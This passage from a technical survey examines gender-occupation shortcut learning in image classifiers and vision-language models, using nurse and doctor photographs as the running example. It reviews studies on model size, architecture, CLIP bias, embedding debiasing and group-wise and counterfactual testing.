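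*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) uses "bias amplification" in another sense. It compares the error gap between two groups under one shared model with the gap between two separate models, each trained on one group. Suppose the separate models have errors of 0.10 for men and 0.14 for women, and the shared model has errors of 0.08 and 0.16. The gap grows from 0.04 to 0.08, a ratio of 2, and any ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

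In regression experiments on penalties and training time, models with more parameters than training examples generally amplified the gap between groups, and those with fewer generally reduced it. Both effects grew as the penalty weakened or training continued. With close to one parameter per example, the gap first shrank and then grew, which suggests there can be a best penalty or stopping time. In other experiments, the minority group's error peaked at a model size that depended on the number of inputs per example, and some differences between groups persisted no matter how large the model became.

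These results are only indirectly about shortcuts, since the ratio can exceed 1 even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no spurious correlation. The ratio also gives no information about the complete set, where a separate model for men would be trained only on doctors.

### Complicated signs of occupation and missing ones

Sreekumar and Boddeti's *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. They trained fully connected networks of different sizes on artificial data points and varied how hard the core rule was and how many examples broke the link between the label and the spurious attribute.

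When the core rule was complicated but always gave the right answer, larger networks relied less on the shortcut than smaller ones, which could not learn the rule and used the shortcut instead. When the classes overlapped, so that the core feature could not always determine the label, larger networks relied on the shortcut more, especially if few examples contradicted it. When the core rule was a simple straight boundary, the shortcut hardly affected even standard training until it matched the label in about 99% of the data.

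The second case matches the theorem from 2020, which assumed a core feature that points to the wrong label for some images. Both cases are possible in hospital photographs. If the occupation is clear only from a combination of badge, tools and setting, a larger network has a better chance of learning it. If many pictures show only plain scrubs, no network can determine the occupation from them, and a large one may use gender and memorise the exceptions. The experiments are a reason to look through the photographs before choosing a network size, but they used simple artificial data and so don't provide a rule for choosing it.

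### Transformers and convolutional networks

A builder also has to choose an architecture. Convolutional networks such as ResNet start with small neighbouring areas of an image and gradually combine them. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and share information between all of them, so they can combine distant cues as early as the first layer.

Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Biased Attention*, compared the two on photographs of CEOs, engineers, nurses and school teachers from Google image search. They made two training sets of 3,600 images. One had equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. In the other, 90% of the CEOs and engineers were men and 90% of the nurses and teachers were women. They fine-tuned four pretrained networks of each kind on each set five times, for a total of 80 models, and tested them all on 1,200 gender-balanced images. They measured how much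 accuracy differed between models trained on the two sets.

The average difference was 0.17 for the transformers and 0.11 for the convolutional networks. Mandal and colleagues conclude that transformers amplify gender bias more, and suggest that the transformers' wider view of the image lets them pick up more cues to gender.

There are good reasons to doubt that the architecture caused the difference. Mandal and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of the transformers but only the last two blocks of the convolutional networks. They also report each difference as a percentage of the accuracy after balanced training, so we can estimate that accuracy. The transformers seem to have reached only about 42% to 48%, in a task where guessing gives 25%, while the convolutional networks reached about 54% to 74%. The transformers may therefore have been poorly trained. ResNet-152, a convolutional network,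 also had as large a difference (0.18) as most of the transformers.

Model size had no consistent effect among the transformers. The large version did better than the base version with small patches (0.13 against 0.17) but worse with large patches (0.20 against 0.18).

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a small white square to every training image, placed so that its position correlated completely with the label, and then tested the networks on images without the square. Transformers lost the most accuracy, convolutional networks lost the least, and plain fully connected networks fell in between. A higher learning rate made all three rely more on the square. But transformers may be particularly suited to learning a purely positional cue, and gender is not a purely positional cue.

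Other comparisons show little difference between convolutional networks and transformers. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds for a large ConvNeXt, against 89.3% for a transformer in earlier work, and found no qualitative difference between the two families. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet. The earlier work, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022), also focuses on large-scale pretraining as a way to improve robustness. In Won and colleagues' breast scans, where the magnet's strength matched the label perfectly, ResNet-50 and a transformer both fell to near chance.

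The pretraining data and the fine-tuning method therefore probably matter more than the choice between these two architectures.

### Choosing a model

Most of the disagreement about size comes from studies that trained differently or measured different things.

| Study | Training | Pretrained | Conflicting images in training | Quantity measured | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
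| Sagawa and colleagues (2020) | Groups reweighted, until the model fits every image | Waterbirds only | Few | Worst-group error | Harmful |
| Pham and colleagues | Standard | Yes | Few | Worst-group error | Helpful on Waterbirds, none on CelebA |
| Pham and colleagues | Standard | No | Few | Worst-group error | None |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Classes balanced | Yes | Few | Worst-group accuracy | Generally helpful with a suitable method |
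| Hall and colleagues | Standard | No | 10% to 30% | Exaggeration of the pattern | Helpful at first, then harmful |
| Bombari and Mondelli | Standard, with a penalty | No | Some | Covariance due to the spurious feature | Some reliance remains in very wide models |
| Sreekumar and Boddeti | Standard or resampled | No | From very few to many | Loss of accuracy when the link breaks | Helpful if the core rule is hard, harmful if it can't always give the answer |

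For the partial set, a medium-sized pretrained network, such as ResNet-50, is a reasonable starting point. The builder can compare it with a smaller and a larger one, tuning the penalty, learning rate and stopping point separately for each, and choose by worst-group accuracy on validation images. A builder who reweights the groups needs to choose the stopping point with particular care. If the training images have no gender labels, the evidence favours the larger pretrained network, but the builder still needs a small labelled set to measure accuracy on the rare groups.

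The 20 conflicting images in the partial set are too few to both train and compare the models, so a small lead for one model size could easily be due to chance.

None of the studies in the table trained models of different sizes on a completely correlated set and then tested them on conflicting images. They therefore provide no evidence that either a small or a large network is safer when trained on such a set.

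## Using a large vision-language model instead of training a classifier

Someone with the complete set could skip training and label photographs with a vision-language model, a general model already trained on a huge number of images and their accompanying text. Those images very likely include some female doctors and male nurses, which the complete set lacks. But most of the images come from the web, where captions also link occupations with gender, so the model may also have learned a gender shortcut.

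### How a model labels images without training examples

Using a model this way, with no training examples for the task, is known as zero-shot classification. CLIP, the best-known model for it, has two networks. One turns an image into an embedding (a long list of numbers), and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, the user writes one caption per label, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a doctor", and picks the one whose embedding is more similar to the image's. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

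$$s(x, t) = \frac{f(x) \cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert\, \lVert g(t) \rVert},$$

where $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $g(t)$ is the embedding of text $t$. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The similarities are usually close together, so Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, multiply them by 100 before converting them to probabilities. With two labels, this gives

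$$P(\text{doctor} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-100\,[s(x,\,\text{doctor}) - s(x,\,\text{nurse})]}}.$$

Small differences in similarity therefore matter. For example, the signs of occupation might move the difference by 0.01 towards the right label, while gender moves it by 0.02 towards the stereotype.

| Image | Similarity to "doctor" minus similarity to "nurse" | Probability of "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
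| Male doctor | +0.03 | 95% |
| Female doctor | −0.01 | 27% (wrong) |
| Male nurse | +0.01 | 73% (wrong) |
| Female nurse | −0.03 | 5% |

The model gets every conflicting image wrong, just as the two-input model did when its gender signal was twice as strong as its occupation signal.

A generative vision-language model answers questions about an image in words. It converts patches of the image into vectors called visual tokens, which pass through the same transformer layers as the words of the question. The user might ask "Is this person a nurse or a doctor?" and use the answer as the label.

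### How the shortcut gets in

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* traces CLIP's gender associations to its training data. Several versions of CLIP were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. For each of 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, the paper finds the images that have the word in their caption and show only women or only men. The share of these images that show women measures the bias in the data. The paper measures the bias in the model by comparing the word's similarity to pictures of women with its similarity to pictures of men.

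A straight line fitted to the first measure explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the second, depending on which pictures of people the test used. The relationship held across 12 CLIP models. This is strong evidence that much of the bias comes from the data, although nobody retrained CLIP on altered captions to test the cause directly. The gender labels came from an automatic classifier that sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden, which could exaggerate the link for occupations with distinctive uniforms.

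A user of a large vision-language model usually can't count the male and female nurses and doctors in its training data, as someone training a classifier on 1,000 photographs can. The companies behind many models don't release their training images, and even with a public collection, someone would first have to label gender in hundreds of millions of images.

Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, looked for the association in health care. They gave four CLIP-style models the caption "Photo of a nurse" and retrieved the 100 most similar pictures from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 face photographs chosen for demographic balance. Between 1% and 10% of the retrieved faces were male. Averaged over the four models, the figure was 68% for "surgeon" and 56% for "general practitioner". For some specialties, the results varied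 widely between models. The top matches for "dermatologist" were 81% male in one model and 13% male in another.

The nurse result looks extreme partly because it covers only the top 100 matches in a very large collection. If similarity scores follow a bell curve and women's average is half a standard deviation above men's, about 85% of the top 100 will be women, even though the two groups overlap a lot. The test also used images of faces, which give little information about occupation. It shows that gender affects similarity to "nurse", but not whether a stethoscope and a white coat would outweigh gender.

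### More data and larger models

Collecting more images from the same source repeats the same pattern, and this seems to be true even at web scale. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. The smaller sets were random samples of the largest, and every model processed 100 billion examples, with images repeated where necessary, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding different images.

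They first asked how often a random ImageNet picture was more similar to "male" than to "female". The table gives the percentages.

| Model size | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 83.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| Large | 88.2 | 86.4 | 85.5 |
| Huge | 86.8 | 85.0 | 86.6 |

Wang and colleagues compared "nurse" with "doctor" on FairFace pictures of men and women, and did the same for four other pairs of roles. Neither more training data nor a larger model consistently changed the association between gender and occupation. In the largest model, increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs did not weaken it.

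The content of the training data seems to affect a model's bias more than the amount of data does. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models with 102 million to 5 billion parameters. The training dataset predicted how biased a model was, while parameter count and dataset size had no significant effect. The most biased models were trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality. However, Ghate and colleagues measured whether models associate groups of people with pleasant or unpleasant things, and a model could do well on that test and still link nurses with women.

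Birhane and colleagues found that the effect of a larger training dataset depended on the size of the model. They tested 14 CLIP-style models on 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts. For each portrait, the models chose among eight labels, including "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". Three of the architectures had separate versions trained on LAION-400M and on the larger LAION-2B, which has about 2 billion image-text pairs. The table shows the percentage of men in each group whom the models labelled "criminal", with LAION-400M first and LAION-2B second.

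| Group | ViT-B-32 (151 million parameters) | ViT-B-16 (150 million) | ViT-L-14 (428 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99 → 80 | 89 → 49 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino men | 98 → 51 | 84 → 38 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 89 → 33 | 63 → 27 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian men | 89 → 10 | 42 → 10 | 0 → 29 |

More data lowered the rate in both smaller models and raised it sharply in the large one. But the large model already applied insulting labels before the increase, and much of the change was a shift from one such label to another. For Black men, its average probability for "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points while its probability for "suspicious person" fell by 65, and "human being" gained only about one point.

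This finding does not establish a general rule about large models, because the comparison included only one large architecture, which also cuts images into smaller patches than the other two. LAION's makers also filtered the two collections differently, requiring a similarity of 0.3 between image and caption for the smaller one and 0.28 for the larger. Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or a different caption template could easily reverse the results. Their finding still gives users good reason to test the exact model and captions they plan to use.

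### Models that answer questions

A generative model can describe a whole scene, but it may still rely on one misleading cue. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested this with a benchmark built from the mistakes of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They began with 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out 194 errors that a spurious correlation could explain, such as saying that someone walking with ski poles is skiing.

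To check each explanation, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a question if removing the feature raised at least one of three models' accuracy by at least 30 percentage points. This left 124 spurious patterns, each with one original image and ten generated ones that contain the feature.

All 15 models tested did worse than random guessing on the original images. The table gives accuracy in percent for the two model families that came in two sizes.

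| Model | Original images | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 31.5 | 38.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 33.9 | 42.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

Scores below chance are less surprising given that Yang and colleagues chose questions that had misled GPT-4o. The comparison between model sizes is more informative and shows no consistent benefit from a larger model. On the original images, the two Llama models' scores differ by only eight questions out of 124.

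Instructions helped somewhat. A prompt that warned about spurious features and asked the model to describe them before answering raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%, and Qwen 7B's from 38% to 52%. Fine-tuning helped more. After training on generated images for some of the patterns, Qwen 7B's score on patterns it had not seen rose from 35% to 78%, but its overall performance fell by 14%. SpuriVerse has no gender category, so these gains may not carry over to nurses and doctors.

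Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, studied how models infer gender from occupation, the reverse of the shortcut in nurse and doctor classifiers. They generated pictures of workers whose gender was not visible, with 60 images for each of 15 occupations. Four generative models with 7 or 8 billion parameters described the pictures, and three of them almost never mentioned gender. When the question forced a choice between male and female, the answers were mostly male, even for several jobs that women usually do.

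| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Images the four models labelled female |
|---|---|---|
| Chef | 26% | 0% in all four |
| Scientist | 49% | 2% to 12% |
| Nurse | 87% | 42% to 67% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 3% to 12% |

Nurse was one of the few occupations that some models labelled mostly female. The models therefore combine a general default to male with associations for particular jobs. The study did not include doctors, and it tested which gender the models assigned to a given occupation, so its results don't show how often the same models would call a female doctor a nurse.

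Marin-Llobet and colleagues also measured gender associations inside the models. They mapped the vector for each image patch into the word-embedding space and counted how many of the 20 nearest words in a list of male and female terms were of each gender. Some pictures, such as those of florists, had a female association in the middle layers that faded before the output, and the model answered "male". The same pattern appeared more weakly in a version of one model without instruction tuning, so it probably began in pretraining.

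They then changed only the colour of a nurse's scrubs. Pink scrubs more than doubled the model's internal female association compared with blue ones. This shows that clothing, which is part of the core feature in this task, can also carry a gender signal. However, the experiment used only one model and did not test whether colour changes the label "nurse".

Other results from 2026 do not show clearly whether larger models rely less on shortcuts. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models whether a photograph showed, for example, a female doctor, and reports less bias in the 13-billion-parameter version of InstructBLIP. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested a different shortcut, in which a model follows the transcript of a video clip when the picture and sound suggest another answer. Across five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on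 such clips ranged from 35.5% to 46.8%, with no consistent trend by size. Without the transcript, the systems answered correctly on 63% to 73% of the clips, so the transcript was overriding evidence that they could use. In a separate comparison on a set of difficult clips, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 28.7% correctly, against 25.8% for a 3-billion-parameter version.

The largest model in these three 2026 studies has 13 billion parameters, so the studies don't show whether the largest commercial models of 2026 label female doctors correctly. None of the studies varies model size and training data separately.

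### Removing gender from the embeddings

A user of a CLIP-style model can try to correct its embeddings without retraining it. The most common method, projection, removes the part of an embedding that lies along the gender directions. Let $A$ be a matrix with two columns, the average embedding of pictures of men and the average embedding of pictures of women. For the embedding $v$ of a caption such as "a photo of a nurse", the corrected version is

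$$v_{\text{proj}} = v - Pv, \qquad P = A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}.$$

$Pv$ is the part of $v$ that is a linear combination of the two columns. Removing it leaves the caption with zero similarity to both the average man and the average woman.

Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, show that this has a side effect. Removing $Pv$ makes the embedding shorter, and cosine similarity divides by length. Every association at right angles to the gender directions therefore grows by the factor

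$$\frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert v - Pv \rVert},$$

which is greater than 1 whenever there was any gender component to remove. If the caption also favours young people over old ones, that bias becomes stronger. For concepts that overlap with gender, a second term can increase or reduce the bias, so the result is harder to predict.

Their alternative, WRING, replaces the missing part with a neutral one of the same length:

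$$v_{\text{WRING}} = v - Pv + \lVert Pv \rVert\, w, \qquad w = \frac{A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\lVert A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}\mathbf{1} \rVert}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and $w$ is a unit vector equally similar to the male and female averages. The embedding rotates without changing length, and its similarity to anything at right angles to gender stays the same.

For example, a caption embedding of length 1 might have a similarity of 0.6 to women, 0 to men and 0.2 to young people, with these three directions at right angles to each other. Projection then leaves a vector of length 0.8, so the other similarities grow by a factor of 1.25.

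| Version | Similarity to men | Similarity to women | Similarity to young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| WRING | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

In image-retrieval tests on three CLIP models, WRING reduced the targeted bias and changed other biases much less than projection did. The two methods differed less in classification accuracy. Gerych and colleagues corrected for gender in the CelebA hair-colour task, then measured worst-group accuracy for gender and for three attributes they had not targeted. They also included FairerCLIP, which needs labels and training. All figures are percentages.

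| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Projection | 78.9 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 84.6 |
| WRING | 80.6 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 84.2 |

WRING improved the gender result by 1.7 points more than projection did, and the two methods were within a point of each other on everything else. The accuracy gap for skin tone grew from 5.3 points to 8.9 with WRING and to 6.4 with projection. WRING is a reasonable replacement for projection, but these results don't show that it avoids side effects in practice.

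Nurses and doctors are a harder case than the example because occupation is probably not at right angles to gender in these embeddings. If pink scrubs move an image's embedding towards both "nurse" and "woman", removing the gender component also removes some evidence of occupation. WRING's guarantee does not cover this overlap, and Gerych and colleagues tested hair colour, not occupation. Anyone using either method needs photographs of female doctors and male nurses to check whether the labels have improved.

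## Testing a trained classifier group by group and with altered images

A network trained on the 1,000 photographs and a vision-language model used without training can fail in the same way, so the same tests work for both. The simplest test is to measure accuracy separately for male doctors, female doctors, male nurses and female nurses.

### Accuracy in each group

The test set needs plenty of female doctors and male nurses, so someone usually has to collect them on purpose. All four groups should come from the same new source. If the male doctors come from the original picture library and the female doctors from hospital websites, a difference in accuracy could be due to lighting or image quality.

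The builder should report the four accuracies, the worst of them, and the gap between images that match the training pattern and images that conflict with it:

$$\text{gap} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{male doctors}} + \text{acc}_{\text{female nurses}}\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{female doctors}} + \text{acc}_{\text{male nurses}}\big)$$

The gap is useful because a classifier can have low worst-group accuracy without using gender. Classifiers A and B below have the same average and worst-group accuracies, but A predicts "doctor" too often, while B uses gender. All figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

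| Classifier | Male doctors | Female doctors | Male nurses | Female nurses | Average | Worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 20 |

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on CelebA images in which 80% of the old people were men and 80% of the young people were women. Overall test accuracy was 79.5%. It was 90.4% for old men and 91.5% for young women, but about 35 points lower for old women (54.2%) and young men (56.8%).

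### How many images each group needs

A measured accuracy is an estimate from a sample. If a classifier gets a share $p$ of a group right and the test has $n$ images of that group, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 11 points for 50 images and about 4 points for 400. When all four groups have the same size and similar accuracy, the gap has the same margin of error as a single group's accuracy. Fifty images per group are therefore enough to detect a 20-point gap, but detecting a 5-point gap takes about 250 per group.

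The formula fails for very small groups. If a classifier gets ten out of ten female doctors right, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is clearly too small. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, puts the true accuracy between 72% and 100%.

Worst-group accuracy also tends to come out too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. Suppose the true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups. By chance, some of the measured accuracies will be above 80% and others below, and the lowest is the one reported. If the four measurements are equally noisy, the lowest will be about one standard error below 80% on average.

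| Images per group | 95% margin for one group | Average reported worst, if every group is truly at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points | 74% |
| 100 | 8 points | 76% |
| 400 | 4 points | 78% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 79% |

This matters less when one group is far behind the others, because the same group will come last in almost any sample. When the groups are close, the builder can use validation images to find the worst group and then measure that group's accuracy on separate test images. Choosing between models causes the opposite error. If someone compares twenty models and keeps the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation images, that figure will probably be too high, because chance is likely to have raised the chosen model's score.

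### Other differences between the groups

Even a precisely measured gap may not be entirely due to gender. The women in the test photographs might more often stand in a ward and the men in an office, and the classifier might be responding to the room.

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* measures how much such differences matter in four image collections used to test vision-language models for gender bias. Objects alone predict gender in all four, including COCO, with accuracies from 71% on FACET to 81% on PHASE. The researchers then made small changes to the images that don't affect a person's apparent gender, such as shifting the colours, blacking out some objects or blurring the background, and measured the models' bias again. For models that answer questions, they measured bias as the difference between men and women in how often the model answered "yes" to questions such as whether the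 person could become a nurse.

Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the measured bias by an average of 20.1% for LLaVA-OneVision, a question-answering model, and 16.6% for one CLIP model. A light background blur changed LLaVA-OneVision's bias score on the COCO collection by 166%. Changing the brightness, which has little connection with gender in most of these collections, usually changed the question-answering models' scores by less than 10%. The models' ranking by bias also changed. On FACET, blacking out objects moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased.

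The largest percentages make the changes look bigger than they are because they are relative to the original score. If the original difference between men and women was 1 percentage point, a 166% increase would bring it to 2.7 points. The experiments show that objects and backgrounds affect the measurement, but they don't show how much of the original bias these account for. The changed rankings are more worrying because people use these collections to choose between models.

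The paper recommends reporting each bias score with its sensitivity to such changes. It suggests that a model with a bias of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50%. That example is unconvincing, because a 50% increase would raise the second model's bias only to 0.045, the same as the first model's bias after a 10% decrease. Reporting both numbers is still good advice. The builder of the nurse and doctor classifier could repeat the four-group test with blurred backgrounds. If the gap falls from 20 points to 12, the setting probably explains part of it.

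### Changing only the apparent gender

A more direct test is to change the apparent gender of the person in each photograph, keep everything else the same, and see whether the classifier's label changes. The flip rate is the share of photographs whose label changes. A classifier that uses only visual evidence of occupation should have a flip rate of zero.

In practice, some labels will flip for other reasons. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, asked vision-language models to guess people's education and salary from a photograph. Mirroring the pictures left to right changed about 9% of the answers on education and 18% of those on salary.

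If the test starts from male doctors whom the classifier labels correctly, every flip has to be from "doctor" to "nurse", so even random flips will look like a gender stereotype. The builder can check for this by editing each photograph twice, once to show a woman and once to show a different man. Suppose that, for 200 male doctors, the label changes to "nurse" in 44 cases (22%) after the first edit and 12 cases (6%) after the second. The change of gender then accounts for about 16 percentage points.

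A classifier can use gender and still have a flip rate of zero. In the two-input example with a gender signal half as strong as the occupation signal, changing the gender lowers a doctor's score from 1.0 to 0.6. The label is still "doctor", even though gender supplied a fifth of the original score. A doctor with a weaker occupation signal might be mislabelled. The builder should record the change in the predicted probability as well as the flips.

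Unlike the four-group test, this one can start from the complete set's own source, because the editor turns male doctors into female doctors.

### Making the altered images and checking them

Current image editors take a photograph and a written instruction, and generate a new version of the picture. Chen and colleagues started with eight real photographs for each of six occupations, including doctor and nurse. They used Nano Banana Pro, an editor from Google, to make ten versions of each photograph, covering two genders and five racial groups. They told the editor to change only the face and to keep the clothing, pose, expression, lighting and background, but they allowed the hairstyle to change where the new face would otherwise look wrong.

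Because the editor generates a new picture, it can also change things that should stay the same. Chen and colleagues found an average pixel difference of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so the edits were mostly but not entirely confined to the face. In 12.1% of the images, the person's expression differed from the usual one for that photograph. The same problem affects *GeoBiaset* (2026), a test of whether models guess a photograph's location differently depending on who is in it. The editor is instructed to keep the background, but the paper warns that the background and composition may still vary.

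Some of these unwanted changes follow stereotypes. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) made 5,040 edits of 84 portraits with three editors. None of their instructions asked for a different skin tone, but skin became lighter in 62% to 71% of the results. In a separate experiment, they asked two of the editors to show people in various occupations. One editor shifted the person's apparent gender towards the stereotype for the job 84% of the time, and the other did so 86% of the time.

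Seo and colleagues changed the occupation in an image and checked what happened to the person's gender, whereas the flip test changes the gender and checks whether the classifier's occupation label changes. But an image-editing tool that associates gender with occupation might also replace a doctor's white coat with scrubs when it changes him into a woman. The scrubs would then be valid evidence for the label "nurse", and the flip rate would overstate the classifier's reliance on gender.

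One precaution is to limit the area the editor can change. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) edits only a crop around each person, makes several candidates and discards the bad ones. The crop protects the background outside it but not the clothing. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) regenerates only the regions that matter for apparent gender, to preserve both the clothing and the background. Editing only the face also protects the clothing, but it leaves a woman's face on a man's body, and the classifier may still respond to the body. The flip rate would then understate the classifier's reliance on gender.

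The mismatch between face and body can itself also affect the answers. In Chen and colleagues' test, the models' salary estimates were 11.2% higher for men than for women when the edited gender matched that of the person in the original photograph, and 14.8% higher when it did not. The mismatch may therefore have added to the measured bias, but the bias was present without it.

People should check the edited images, because automatic judges can score them too highly. On a five-point scale for edit success, the models that Seo and colleagues used as judges gave one editor's images an average of 4.63, while human raters gave the same images 3.86. For the nurse and doctor test, a reviewer who hasn't seen the classifier's answers can compare the images in each pair and discard the pair if the clothing, equipment or setting has changed. The report should include the number of discarded pairs,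 since the failed edits may not be a random sample.

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* avoids generative editing because the editing models have biases of their own. That is reasonable for studying backgrounds and objects, but the hue shifts and blurring it uses instead cannot turn a male doctor into a female one. Edited photographs can also serve as training data, but the classifier would then learn the editing model's mistakes.

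### Why covering the face does not remove gender

The experiments by Meister and colleagues show why a classifier may still use gender even if covering every face does not change its accuracy in any group.

A network trained on COCO photographs with the whole person blacked out along their outline could still predict the gender label with an AUC of 79.6%. Some of that information came from the shape of the outline, but the AUC was still 70.8% when a rectangle hid the shape. Even a white rectangle on a black background, which shows only the person's position and size in the picture, gave an AUC of 58.0%. People labelled female filled 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for people labelled male.

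Removing these cues one by one would not work either, because there are so many. COCO records 80 kinds of object, and knowing which of 30 randomly chosen kinds were present was enough to predict gender with an AUC of 66.8%. Meister and colleagues also examined an existing method that trains a network to erase whatever reveals gender, and found that 76.8% of the pixels it erased were in the background rather than on the person. In hospital photographs, such a method might well erase the stethoscope or the uniform, which the classifier needs.

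These results show that information about gender is still available after masking, but not that an occupation classifier uses it. Meister and colleagues make this distinction and recommend measuring performance separately for each group instead of trying to hide gender from the model. Masking also has a drawback as a test, since a classifier trained without covered faces may make mistakes simply because the masked images are unfamiliar.

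### Searching for an unknown shortcut

For all these tests, the builder must already suspect that the classifier relies on gender. If it relies on something that nobody has labelled, such as a desk or a hospital logo, the builder can look for a pattern in its mistakes. Three kinds of method do this automatically, and they need occupation labels for the test images but not gender labels.

One method, Domino, which Jain and colleagues compare with their own, represents each image by its CLIP embedding and looks for clusters in which the classifier makes many mistakes. It then finds a phrase that fits the centre of each cluster.

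Jain and colleagues look for a direction instead. For each label, they take the CLIP embeddings of held-out images and train a linear classifier to separate those that the network got right from those it got wrong. The classifier computes

$$h(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $x$ is the embedding of an image and $w$ is the direction that best separates the two sets. The most negative values of $h$ belong to the images that most resemble the network's mistakes. To name the pattern, the method compares a general caption, such as "a photo of a person", with more specific ones, and picks the caption whose additional words point furthest in the direction of the mistakes.

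They tested this on the network that classified age. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the method flagged as likely mistakes, and the captions it selected mentioned gender. Domino also identified gender, but some of its phrases were oddly specific, such as "a photo of carole lombard". But Domino can separate several problems within one class, whereas a single direction captures only the most prominent one.

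The third method, Bias-to-Text, works with words from the start. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, use a captioning model to describe every misclassified image of a class and collect the words that come up often. Many of those words will describe the whole class, so they give each word $a$ the score

$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}}),$$

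where $\text{sim}$ is the average CLIP similarity between the word and a set of images. A word that fits the mistakes better than the correct images gets a positive score. For blond people in CelebA, "man" scored 1.06 and "actress" −1.63. For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61, while "bird" scored −0.09 because it fits both sets equally well.

The method also found mistakes that nobody had planted. On ImageNet, a CLIP model often labelled ants as bees when the picture contained a flower. However, the method can find only what the captions mention, and Kim and colleagues warn that captions may be uninformative for unusual material such as medical images.

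All three methods find features that accompany mistakes but may not cause them. If the female doctors in the test set mostly wear scrubs and the male doctors wear white coats, the methods will return both "woman" and "scrubs" for the misclassified doctors. The builder then has to test each candidate by sorting the images into groups again or editing one feature at a time.

### When the test images share the complete correlation

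None of these searches can find the gender shortcut if the test images come from the same source as the complete set. A classifier that uses only gender gets all of those images right, so there are no mistakes to cluster, separate from the correct images or describe.

A real classifier will make some mistakes, but they reveal little about a gender shortcut because every doctor in such a test set is a man. The word "man" therefore fits the misclassified and correctly classified doctors about equally well and scores close to zero, and gender cannot define a direction or a cluster that separates them. At best, the mistakes might give an indirect clue. For example, if the misclassified doctors often have long hair, the classifier may be taking them for women.

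Partial correlation makes the shortcut harder to find, but not impossible. When Jain and colleagues used validation images with the same 80% pattern as the training images, their method still identified gender as the shortcut. However, their validation set included 810 old women and 810 young men who broke this pattern. A 200-image test set from the same source as the partial set would have only about four conflicting images, too few to show a pattern, but 10,000 images would include about 200.

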